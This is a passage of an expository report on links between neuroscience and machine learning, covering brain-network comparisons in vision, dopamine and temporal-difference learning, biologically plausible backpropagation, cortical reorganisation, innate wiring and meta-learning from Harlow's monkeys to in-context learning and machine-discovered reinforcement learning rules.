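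They also argue that networks account for almost none of what psychologists have learned about human vision. The best-known mismatch comes from Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who in 2019 showed people and networks pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When the answer was one of the two animals, people went by shape 96% of the time and a standard convolutional network 22%. This gap has since narrowed a great deal, and in 2023 a Google vision transformer with 22 billion weights went by shape 87% of the time.

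Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, accept that networks often fail to reproduce what psychologists have found, but would keep deep learning and change what the networks are trained to do. Biological vision evolved for understanding scenes and preparing skilled actions, and labelling photographs is a poor substitute for either. That seems a reasonable reply, but it means accepting that networks trained on photographs are not yet good models of human vision.

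The match between a network's layers and the brain's regions is also weaker evidence for a hierarchy in the brain than it looks. *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations* (St-Yves, Allen and colleagues, 2023) trained networks directly on fMRI data from the human visual areas V1 to V4. A network with one shared chain of layers learned a hierarchy, but one with a separate branch for each area did not, and it still predicted the activity accurately. So a hierarchy is only one way to produce these responses, and the accuracy of a hierarchical network does not show that the brain uses one.

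### Pictures that only a network recognises

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, devised a test that avoids some of these problems. They made metamers for neural networks. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look the same. For example, a screen can imitate pure yellow light with a mixture of red and green, because both produce the same responses in the eye.

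Researchers recorded how one layer of a network responded to a photograph. They then took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced almost the same activity in that layer. Every later layer also responded similarly to the two images, so the network gave both the same label. If the network discards the same details that people do, people should recognise the second image as well.

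People could mostly recognise the images from early layers. For the deepest layers, people choosing among 16 categories did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks. Vision networks trained without labels had the same problem, as did two networks trained to recognise speech. Changes in training and design made the images easier for people to recognise, but did not eliminate the problem in any network.

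Four of the first five vision networks had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a leading test of how well networks predict neurons' responses, so a network can score high on that test and still fail in this way. Other networks also had trouble with the images that people could not recognise. Each network therefore seems to ignore some details that other networks use and that the task does not require it to ignore. The networks clearly do not ignore the same details as people. People may have similar quirks, but nobody can run gradient descent on a person's brain to find out.

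### Better networks have stopped matching brains better

The 2014 results suggested that networks would become better models of the brain as they became better at recognising objects, and for some years they did. Then *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks against recordings from IT in two monkeys and found that the more accurate networks predicted the neurons' activity less well. A network that got 74.3% of ImageNet pictures right predicted it as accurately as one that got 84.9% right.

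Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that on the standard test, networks' predictions of IT improved until the networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At the peak, the networks explained about half of the neural variance. In a larger collection of networks, EVA-02, a 2023 model that names objects better than people do, matched IT about as well as a small network from 2019. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the strongest networks have learned to use backgrounds, textures and even watermarks as shortcuts.

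The decline can be avoided. In the 2023 study, the team used a game in which people marked the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. The team then used marks on 200,000 images to train six networks, with an extra penalty for relying on other parts of the image. These networks predicted monkey IT cortex better than any of the others, so the networks' training was a bigger obstacle than their design.

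The networks in these collections differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. They found a plateau instead of a fall. Their fitted curves are

match to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55·C^(−0.16),

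match to behaviour = 1 − 1.4·C^(−0.06),

where C is the computation used in training, in units of ten trillion operations, and the match to behaviour measures how closely a network's mistakes resemble those of primates. If C rises from one million to one billion, the match to behaviour goes from 0.39 to 0.60, but the match to neurons only goes from 0.42 to 0.46. On this curve, no amount of computation takes it past 0.48.

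Whether the match has levelled off or declined, engineering progress no longer makes networks more brain-like inside, at least on these tests. The tests use rather little data, though. The IT part of Gokce and Schrimpf's score, for example, comes from 168 electrodes. However, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that vision models that match human brain scans more closely also agree more with one another and generalise better. This could be true across a wide range of models even if the match declines among the best ones.

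Researchers disagree about how to measure the match between a model and a brain. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should match a brain as closely as brains match each other. Models of the mouse visual cortex get almost 90% of the way to this standard. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied it to 47 networks and ten people who had watched more than a thousand three-second videos in a scanner. When they used weighted mixtures of units, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. But one person's scans are noisy, which makes them a much easier standard to meet than the average of the other nine people's scans.

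Networks with very different designs, goals and training data tied for first in most brain areas. To separate them, Höfling and colleagues compared how each area relates to all the others. The activity of V1 in one person predicts some areas of another person's brain well and others badly, and this pattern is nearly the same from person to person. A network layer that works like V1 should have the same pattern. None of the networks reproduced these patterns as well as human brains did. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which had the highest ordinary scores, did poorly on this test in most areas.

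Results from EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, are also mixed. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) compared vision and language models with networks trained on EEG recordings and found some agreement in many cases, but the agreement did not increase with the size of the EEG networks. All the recordings came from people watching a single series, which may have limited the result.

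Ohmae and Ohmae (2026), in *Brain-AI convergence*, review evidence that the cortex's responses to language most closely resemble those of networks trained to predict the next word, and conclude that the brain also learns language largely by prediction. But Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed popular datasets in 2024 and found that simple features, such as the length of a sentence and its position in a passage, accounted for a good deal of the measured resemblance between models and the brain. The resemblance may be real, but showing that it is related to prediction requires careful controls.

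### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

Comparing features does not show how each system learned them. The best evidence that brains and machines share a learning rule concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release across much of the brain.

Temporal-difference learning keeps a running estimate V of how much reward lies ahead. At each step it calculates an error,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

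where r is the reward just received and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. It then adds αδ to V(now), where α sets the speed of learning. A change in the prediction counts as an error too.

Suppose that a light comes on at an unpredictable time and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the errors are:

| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
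|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 1 |
| Second trial | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third trial | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 |
| Trained, but no juice comes | 1 | −1 |

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found this pattern in monkeys. At first, dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal instead of the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

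The history of temporal-difference learning bears on premise 3, that the working algorithms came from the brain. Gershman points out that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wrote about animal conditioning in 1981 and again in 1990, using largely the same experimental data. Only the later work used temporal-difference learning, which they had developed in between by working out what problem a learner has to solve. Gershman argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto should have found the method in 1981. The research linking the method to dopamine came in the mid-1990s.

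This is a strong argument that the algorithm did not come from neurons, though Sutton and Barto's interest in how animals learn may have led them to the right problem.

The evidence for dopamine's role includes a causal test. Rats normally learn nothing about a new signal if an older one already predicts the reward completely. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons when such a reward arrived, creating an artificial prediction error, and the rats then did learn about the new signal. Comparisons between networks and the visual cortex mostly lack tests of this kind.

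Engineering has continued to supply ideas about the brain. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind built programs that learn a range of possible rewards instead of one average. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in a similar way, some responding as if the predicted reward were high and others as if it were low. The standard account of dopamine is not settled. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues found that dopamine release in mice fitted better with a rule that works backward from a reward to its likely causes.

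Temporal-difference learning also covers only part of what a brain has to learn. It estimates how good a situation is, but it does not by itself find the features that distinguish one situation from another. DeepMind's Atari program used a deep network and backpropagation to find those features.

### Could a brain run backpropagation?

Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, calls backpropagation non-biological, and most neuroscientists would agree about its textbook form. The problem lies in how it assigns blame. The error signal for unit j in a hidden layer is

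δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) × Σ wₖⱼδₖ,

where zⱼ is the unit's total input, f′ is the slope of its curve at that point, and the sum runs over the units k in the next layer. The weight wₖⱼ belongs to the connection from j forward to k. To calculate its own error, unit j therefore needs to know the strengths of connections further along the path. Francis Crick, who had turned from DNA to neuroscience, objected in 1989 that nerve fibres do not carry signals backwards in this way. A brain could use a second set of fibres running back, but those would need the same strengths as the forward ones, and nobody knew what would keep the two sets equal.

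The backward weights do not have to equal the forward weights. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the backward weights with fixed random numbers, and their networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually adjusted until the random feedback became useful. The method worked much less well on large tasks such as ImageNet. But in 2019 Mohamed Akrout and colleagues showed that if the backward weights also learn, by a rule that uses only local signals, the network does almost as well on ImageNet as with backpropagation.

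In predictive coding, another theory of how the cortex might learn, each level predicts the activity of the level below and passes on only its prediction errors. Ohmae and Ohmae point out that each level then generates and uses its own errors, whereas in backpropagation the errors come from the output. The difference may matter less than it seems, because James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that under certain conditions a predictive coding network changes its weights almost exactly as backpropagation would.

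So a brain could probably do something close to backpropagation, but whether it does is much less certain. In a 2023 experiment, Valerio Francioni and colleagues at MIT had mice control a picture on a screen with a handful of neurons. Some neurons helped when they were more active and others when they were less active. Signals in each neuron's outer branches differed with its role and predicted how its activity would change with practice. This is evidence that individual cortical neurons receive their own learning signals, as backpropagation requires, but many other learning rules require this too.

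Scientists understand the learning mechanism much better in the cerebellum. A cluster of cells in the brainstem compares predictions with sensory input and sends the error to the cerebellum's large output neurons, the Purkinje cells. The connections that were active just before the error then weaken, without the error having to travel back through several layers.

Many different learning algorithms develop cortex-like features when they train on images or sounds, so finding those features in a network cannot show which algorithm the brain uses. Jacob Cannell, in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, nevertheless takes the fact that many algorithms develop these features as proof that the brain needs only one learning algorithm.

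### Rewired ferrets and blind readers

The case for one learning algorithm starts from the fact that the neocortex has a similar layered structure almost everywhere. In the 1970s, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, an area becomes visual or auditory because of the signals it receives.

Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this on newborn ferrets. Surgeons removed some of the brain areas that nerve fibres from the eyes normally reach, and cut off the usual input to the auditory part of the thalamus, the brain's main relay to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex.

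In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues at the laboratory found that neurons in the rewired auditory cortex preferred lines at particular angles, about as sharply as neurons in the visual cortex do, and that neurons with similar preferences formed clusters. That same year Laurie von Melchner and colleagues at the laboratory tested what the animals perceived. They rewired only one side of the brain and taught the ferrets to go to one place for a light and another for a sound, using lights that only the normal side could detect. When a light then appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets went to the place for a light.

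These results show that incoming signals shape the cortex profoundly, but the rewired cortex still differed from a normal visual cortex. Its map of angles was less orderly, its long-range connections fell between the normal auditory and visual patterns, and the animals' vision was less sharp. Cannell suggests that crude surgery may explain the difference. Alternatively, the auditory cortex may have had some fixed structure that the new input could not change.

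Experiments on blind people provide similar evidence. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that reading Braille activates the primary visual cortex in people who have been blind since early in life. A year later Leonardo Cohen and colleagues disrupted this area with magnetic pulses, and blind readers made more mistakes, so the area contributes to reading. Lore Thaler and colleagues (2011) scanned two blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Recordings with echoes activated their visual cortex more than recordings without echoes.

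In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed ten classic studies of cortical reorganisation and argued that none of them shows a brain area taking on a fundamentally new function. They think training and the loss of a sense strengthen abilities the area already had. For example, auditory cortex in cats born deaf responds to visual signals, but it begins to process sound as soon as the cats get cochlear implants.

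Other evidence fits their view. In 2008 Lotfi Merabet and colleagues blindfolded sighted people for five days while they learned Braille. The participants' visual cortex began to respond to touch, and stopped within a day of the blindfold coming off. That is too fast for new long-distance wiring to grow, so the connections were probably already there. In 2011 Lior Reich and colleagues found that when people born blind read Braille, they activate the same small region that sighted people use for printed words. The region seems suited to reading, whether people see the text or feel it.

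A 2025 study from Makin's group tested reorganisation more directly by scanning three people before and after they had an arm amputated. When they tried to move their missing fingers, the brain's map of the hand was almost unchanged, in one case five years later. The area for the lips had not expanded. Older studies had suggested instead that the area for the face takes over that of a missing hand.

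The critique is convincing about adult brains. It is weaker against the ferret experiments, in which surgery on newborn animals gave an area of cortex a kind of input it would never otherwise have received. Still, these experiments show only that two sensory areas can develop in similar ways, not that the areas for planning, language or movement learn by the same procedure.

### One algorithm or many?

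A cortex with uniform anatomy could still perform different computations in different areas. In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean compare the cortex to a chip whose identical blocks an engineer can configure for different jobs. They propose that the cortex has a varied set of basic operations, including holding something in memory, choosing between alternatives and routing information. This is close to Granger's view that each circuit contributes its own algorithm. If their proposal is right, a machine that reproduces the operations used in vision may lack those used in reasoning.

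The anatomy is also only roughly uniform. The layer that receives most of the input from the thalamus is thick in the primary visual cortex and barely visible in the primary motor cortex. Arbib adds that areas of the brain differ in how they change their connections and in the kinds of learning they support. The hippocampus is important for remembering events, the basal ganglia for learning from reward, and the cerebellum for practised skills.

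Ohmae and Ohmae make the best recent case for uniformity. The neocortex and the cerebellum together contain more than 99% of the brain's cells, and each repeats a fairly uniform circuit. They argue that both learn by predicting what will happen next, and that transformers, though developed independently, use similar principles. But the two circuits learn at different speeds and by different mechanisms, so sharing the goal of reducing prediction errors does not mean they share an algorithm. In their account, the cerebellum quickly learns a rough model of the world, while the neocortex slowly learns a more refined one.

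Even if the cortex used a single algorithm, that would not quite show that engineers already have the general learner. Engineers have reproduced some of the features that the visual cortex develops, but they trained their networks with a rule that did not come from the cortex. They would also have to show that this rule does the same job as the cortex's algorithm across all the cortex's tasks. The wide use of transformers for text, sound and pictures is some evidence that it does, but this evidence comes from engineering and would be just as strong if the cortex used many algorithms.

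### What the genome supplies

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, one of the leaders of the 2025 workshop on neuroscience and AI, thinks the debate puts too much weight on learning. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he argues that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning algorithms. Foals walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt without being taught. Mice raised in a laboratory dig the type of burrow typical of their species, even if they have never seen one.

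The genome is too small to specify every connection in a human brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. Identifying the target of one connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a complete list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few.

Cannell and Zador both accept that the genome is too small to specify each connection in the brain. Cannell infers that nearly all mental algorithms must be learned, while Zador infers that the genome contains compact wiring rules, which evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. A short rule such as "connect neighbouring cells to neighbouring cells" can specify millions of connections. Both conclusions are possible, so we can't determine from the genome's size how much is innate.

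In 1963 Hubel and Wiesel reported that neurons in the visual cortex of kittens with no visual experience already responded most strongly to lines at particular angles. This does not rule out learning, because waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina before the eyes open and might train the cortex. If they do, the genome provides both the training signal and the system that learns from it.

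If an animal learns quickly because it starts with the right wiring, a machine that copies only its learning rule and starts with random weights would learn much more slowly. The machine might catch up with enough data, as vision transformers did even though they had to learn that nearby pixels are related. Evolution can also be seen as a long period of training that machines have to replace with something else.

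### Drives and rewards

A learner also needs a goal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, believes that the neocortex is fairly uniform but is only one of the parts that matter. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he describes it as a machine that learns patterns, builds a predictive model and chooses actions that increase rewards. The brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, contain the instincts. In a later series of essays, he calls these regions the "steering" part of the brain and argues that they determine what counts as a reward.

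There is good evidence that such systems work without being taught. In 2011 Yexica Aponte and colleagues used light to switch on a few hundred hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of well-fed mice, and the mice began to eat within minutes, with no training. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play-fight. These drives can also direct learning. Byrnes suggests that signals from outside the cortex may direct a child's attention to human speech, which would help the child start learning language.

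A copy of the cortical algorithm would therefore lack hunger, curiosity and an interest in faces. Engineers would have to supply a substitute, as they already do for ordinary networks when they choose a loss or a reward. The choice is easy for a narrow task such as labelling pictures. It is much harder to write a reward that would lead a machine to acquire skills nobody had thought of, and the success of machine vision does not show how to do so.

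Byrnes does not consider this an obstacle to general learning, arguing that engineers need to understand only what a useful circuit does, not how its cells do it. In lobsters and crabs, for example, a circuit of about thirty neurons drives the rhythm of the stomach. After decades of work, scientists still cannot fully explain how the circuit functions, but a programmer can produce a rhythm in one line of code. Byrnes expects that the neocortex, too, has a purpose clear enough for people to write their own version.

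The example works because the stomach circuit's purpose is obvious. Nobody can yet describe the neocortex's function nearly as precisely, and Byrnes admits to relying on a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that a rough understanding already exists. Byrnes is more pessimistic about understanding instincts, since evolution may have kept a response with no simple principle behind it just because it helped slightly more often than it hurt. Byrnes thinks engineers could build a general learner without understanding our social instincts, but that understanding them would be very useful for giving the machine human values.

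## Learning to learn in animals and machines

According to Premise 4, the main ability machines still lack is learning how to learn. Animals clearly have this ability, but engineers have also produced it in neural networks in several ways, and language models acquired a form of it without being designed to. The premise is therefore out of date if it means that machines cannot learn to learn at all. It is more plausible if it means that they can do so only within a limited range of tasks, so it is important to know what determines that range.

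### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported giving monkeys a long series of small problems. In each one, the monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one covering a well with food in it and the other an empty well. The food stayed with the same object from trial to trial, but the objects changed sides at random. Usually after six trials, Harlow brought out two new objects and the monkey had to start again.

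A monkey can only guess on the first trial of a problem, so the second trial is the first that can show learning. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that Harlow's monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials in the first 8 problems, hardly better than chance, and on more than 90% in the last 112 of the 344 problems. Each problem used new objects, so the monkeys could not have remembered the answers from earlier problems.

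The best strategy is to pick either object, stay with it if it had food and switch if it did not. This gets half of the first trials and all of the later ones right, or 5.5 out of 6 on average. To learn it, the monkeys had to stop choosing an object they liked even though it never had food, and stop trying the other object after a success. Harlow attributed the second habit to a tendency to explore.

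Later experiments tested how much variety the monkeys needed. In 1953 Arthur Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on only six problems, and afterwards they learned new problems no better than monkeys without that training. In 1968 Riopelle and a colleague found that monkeys given ten new problems a day did better on later problems than monkeys given seven familiar problems and three new ones. But in another experiment four objects were enough. Riopelle presented them in every combination, with each object sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the monkeys could not succeed by memorizing which objects were right and had to go by what had just happened.

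Harlow concluded that the monkeys had acquired a general ability to learn problems of this kind. Medin thought a simpler process might explain it, in which the feedback from expected rewards carries over from one problem to the next. The task is less demanding than it sounds. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) shows that a version with two trials per problem is equivalent to a standard memory test, in which an animal judges whether two pictures match. The skill of learning such problems carried over only slightly from sight to touch. Squirrel monkeys were also slower to learn how to learn if they had first spent 3,000 trials on objects that were rewarded half the time.

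### The inner loop and the outer loop

Engineers call learning to learn *meta-learning* and describe it as one learning process inside another. The inner loop learns a single task, and the outer loop adjusts the inner loop so that the inner loop does better across many tasks. In Harlow's experiment, the inner loop ran for the six trials of a problem and the outer loop for all 344 problems.

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low error. Meta-learning looks for settings φ that give a low error *after* the inner loop has done its work. It minimises

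the average over tasks i of Lᵢ(A(φ, Dᵢ)),

where Dᵢ is the practice data for task i, A is the inner learning procedure, and Lᵢ measures the error on more examples of the same task. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the example of mazes. An agent trained in one maze learns the way through it, while an agent trained in many different mazes learns how to explore a new one.

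The settings φ can be a network's starting weights, the weights of a network that then learns through its activity alone, or the rule a learner uses to update itself.

### Learned starting weights

The best-known method for learning starting weights is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. From shared starting weights θ, the inner loop takes a step of gradient descent on each task:

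θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).

The outer loop then changes the starting weights to reduce the errors that remain after those steps:

θ ← θ − β∇ Σ Lᵢ(θᵢ′).

Here α and β are the step sizes, and the second gradient measures how the final errors depend on the starting point θ.

An invented example with a single weight, θ, shows the effect. Suppose the error is θ² on task 1 and 2(θ − 10)² on task 2, and α is 0.25. Ordinary training on both tasks would settle on θ = 6.67, where the total error is about 67. One step of learning from there solves task 2 but leaves an error of about 11 on task 1. MAML settles on θ = 0, where the total error is 200, but task 1 is already solved and one step on task 2 moves the weight by 0.25 × 40 = 10, to the correct value. Because one step solves task 2 from any starting point, MAML settles on the best starting point for task 1.

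Engineers still use the method. *Adaptive Constraint Propagation* (2026) applies it to a system that makes language models follow grammars and other constraints. The paper reports that the system adapts to a new language or type of constraint in 5 to 10 steps, usually within seconds.

MAML keeps the inner learning rule fixed and improves only the prior. This resembles Anthony Zador's view that animals learn quickly because evolution has given them a good start.

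### A network that learns without changing its weights

A network with memory can learn a new task while all its weights stay fixed. Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this with a recurrent network, which feeds some of its activity back into itself and so retains traces of earlier inputs. They trained it to predict tosses of biased coins by repeating these steps:

1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Pick a coin whose probability of heads, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
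3. Toss the coin ten times and have the network give a probability of heads before each toss.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce the loss, which is −log of the probability the network gave to what happened.

The network is not given p, and p is different for every coin, so the weights cannot store it. The network can only reduce its loss by learning to use the earlier tosses.

Probability theory gives the best possible prediction. After h heads in n tosses, the plausibility of each p is proportional to pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ. The probability that the next toss is heads is the average of p under these plausibilities:

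∫pʰ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dp / ∫pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dp = (h + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Before any tosses this is 1/2. After 3 heads in 4 tosses it is 4/6, or about 0.67.

The trained network comes very close to this formula without being given it. With only 20 memory cells, it learned to keep a count. Heads followed by tails puts it in nearly the same internal state as tails followed by heads, because the order doesn't affect the prediction. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences but only 11 possible numbers of heads, so counting takes far less memory than storing the sequence.

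Gradient descent, the slow outer loop, has produced a fast inner loop that works differently. The inner loop needs no error signals, and a single toss can change its prediction from 0.5 to 0.67. Clearing its memory erases what it has learned about a coin.

### When the new coins are different

The formula is the best possible only for coins drawn the way the training coins were. With other coins, the same network makes predictable mistakes:

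| New coins | Tosses so far | Network's probability of heads | Best probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 3 heads in 4 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Half with p = 0.2, half with p = 0.8 | 3 heads in 4 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Always alternating, heads first | 50 heads in 100 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first two cases the network learns more slowly than it should, but enough tosses will still bring its prediction close to the coin's true bias. In the last case more tosses don't help, because the network has learned to count heads and a count doesn't record the pattern.

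A narrower range of training coins would harm predictions more. If every training coin had a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, an ideal predictor would never give heads a probability above 0.6, even after a thousand heads in a row, because luck would be the only explanation consistent with its training.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested how far one can redirect such a network without retraining it. They trained a recurrent network and a transformer on coins of every bias, then looked for a six-item prefix that would prepare each network for new coins. For a single coin with p = 0.2, an ideal prefix existed, but it consisted of tuned numbers that matched no real toss. For a mixture of coins with p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, no prefix they tried was good enough. Tosses can shift the network's estimate of p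 towards 0.2 or towards 0.8, but they can't restrict it to those two values. Changing the weights solved the problem.

### Dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and their colleagues at DeepMind (2018) proposed that the brain learns to learn in much the same way. They modelled the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the cortex) and the deeper structures connected to it as one recurrent network. In the model, dopamine carries the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning, which slowly adjust the network's connections over many related tasks. The network's activity then becomes a second, faster reinforcement learner.

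They first tested the network on pairs of slot machines whose chances of paying out changed with each new problem. After training, they fixed the weights. The network still tried both machines and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the problem. When the two chances had always added up to 1 in training, it found the better machine faster, because a loss on one machine was also evidence in favour of the other. Like people, the network also learned faster when the payoffs changed often.

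The group then recreated Harlow's experiment with pictures on a simulated screen. An earlier version, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), had tested the network with its learning rate set to zero, on 1,000 pictures it had never seen in training. In the 2018 version, the trained network also needed only one trial to work out which of two new pictures was rewarded, and its progress during training looked much like the monkeys'. But the published curves average only the 14 networks, out of 50, that reached the best performance. The other 36 had the same design and the same kind of training but did worse, so this outer loop was unreliable.

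The simulation shows that dopamine and a recurrent network *could* produce Harlow's result, but only experiments on animals can show whether they do. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, ran a causal test on mice. A mouse licked left or right for water, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, mice became better at following these changes. In one group, the researchers used light after every choice in 30 sessions to block the strengthening of connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex. These mice improved more slowly from session to session. Mice that were already experts could still adjust from trial to trial under the same treatment, but switching off the region's activity impaired their performance. The two-loop theory predicts this, since the outer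 loop needs connections to change and the inner loop needs only activity. The training experiment had only five mice in each group, and blocking the changes slowed the learning but did not stop it.

Newer recordings show how prefrontal activity changes as an animal learns to learn. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) followed four rats through about 9,500 trials each in a maze with three feeding areas. Staying in one area made rewards there less likely, and leaving it made them more likely again. At first the rats' choices depended mostly on whether they had recently been rewarded. Later they would leave a good area briefly and come back, even if they had just found a reward elsewhere. The activity of their prefrontal neurons changed to match. Early on, it moved in opposite directions depending on whether the rat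 had found a reward. By the end it moved towards a pattern associated with leaving in both cases, and when a rat reached a new area the activity reset before the rat knew whether it would find food. The recordings cannot show that these changes caused the new strategy, but they fit the idea that a slow learning process reshapes a faster one.

The history of this theory fits poorly with premise 3, that the working algorithms came from the brain. The idea of learning to learn came partly from psychology, but Wang and Kurth-Nelson describe their theory of the prefrontal cortex as drawing on recent advances in AI. They add that the memory cells of artificial networks inspired an influential older theory of how the brain controls what enters working memory. The evidence points to what this report calls convergence.

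### Learning from examples in a prompt

Language models extended learning to learn to a much wider range of tasks. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights. If a prompt contained a few examples of a task, such as English words followed by their French translations, the model could often handle new cases. It got 77% of two-digit additions right with no examples and 100% with examples. Researchers call this kind of learning from the prompt, with no change to the weights, *in-context learning*.

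Nobody had designed a separate inner loop for it. Genewein and colleagues describe such models as *implicitly* meta-trained. Each document is a little like a new coin, with its own language, subject, author and format, and a model that works these out from the first lines predicts the rest better. Ortega and colleagues had shown that learning to learn can arise even from one continuous stream of data. If a network's memory has a limited number of states, it must keep returning to some of them, and the stretches between returns act as separate tasks. They warned that engineers then have little control over what the network learns to learn.

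Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested this explanation in 2022 by training transformers to name handwritten characters and varying the training data. The networks learned from examples in the input when the data included many rare characters and the same character tended to appear several times in a row, much as unusual words cluster in real text. When the data lacked these features, the networks stored the answers in their weights instead. Recurrent networks did not learn from the input even when the data had these features. A year later Aaditya Singh and colleagues found that transformers can also lose this ability if training continues, as they come to rely on stored answers.

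The examples may not teach a model anything. GPT-3's training data surely included addition, and its prompt may only have made clear what the user wanted. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave models examples with randomly chosen labels, and on many tasks the scores hardly fell. In 2023, however, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found that larger models would follow examples with systematically reversed labels, even though these contradicted what the models had learned in training. So prompts can do more than select a familiar task, at least in large models.

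Models can also pick up a structure from a prompt without being able to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), the prompts described random walks over a hidden grid, with an arbitrary word for each position. Most of the leading models tested could predict the next word well, which requires some knowledge of which positions are neighbours. But models struggled to apply a simple rule to the same grid. They still did badly after three practice rounds in the prompt, each with a 500-step walk and three solved examples of the same rule. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, both from 2025, so newer models may do better.

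### Learning rules discovered by machines

In the most ambitious kind of meta-learning, a program searches for the learning rule itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a program could find alternatives to basic ideas such as temporal-difference learning, which people had developed over many years. The program found a rule by practising on toy problems, and agents using it could also learn Atari games, though not as well as agents using the best human-designed algorithms.

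Five years later a larger version overtook those designs. In temporal-difference learning, people decide that the network should predict future reward, and also how it should correct its predictions. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, left much of this open. Each agent produced probabilities for its actions along with extra numbers that had no set meaning. A second network received these outputs and the rewards and produced targets. The agent's weights θ and the second network's weights η then changed as follows:

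θ ← θ − α∇D(agent's outputs, targets),

η ← η + β∇(reward the agents collect after learning),

where D measures the distance between outputs and targets. The first line is the inner loop, in which an agent learns a game. The second is the outer loop, which changes the targets so that agents following them become better players.

During this process, the extra numbers came to predict events such as large rewards and moments when the agent would be unsure what to do. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports a score of 13.86 for the rule on 57 Atari games, higher than any earlier rule's. (The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is a human player's score.) The machine had discovered the rule on these same games, so it is more impressive that the rule also worked on other sets of games, and that a version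 discovered on 103 environments performed even better.

Unlike Harlow's monkeys, which learned in one trial, an agent that uses the rule still needs long practice at each game. People also designed the outer loop, and the agents still learned by backpropagation. But the rule counts against the assumption that better learning algorithms have to come from studying the brain, since a computer found it by trial and error on games.

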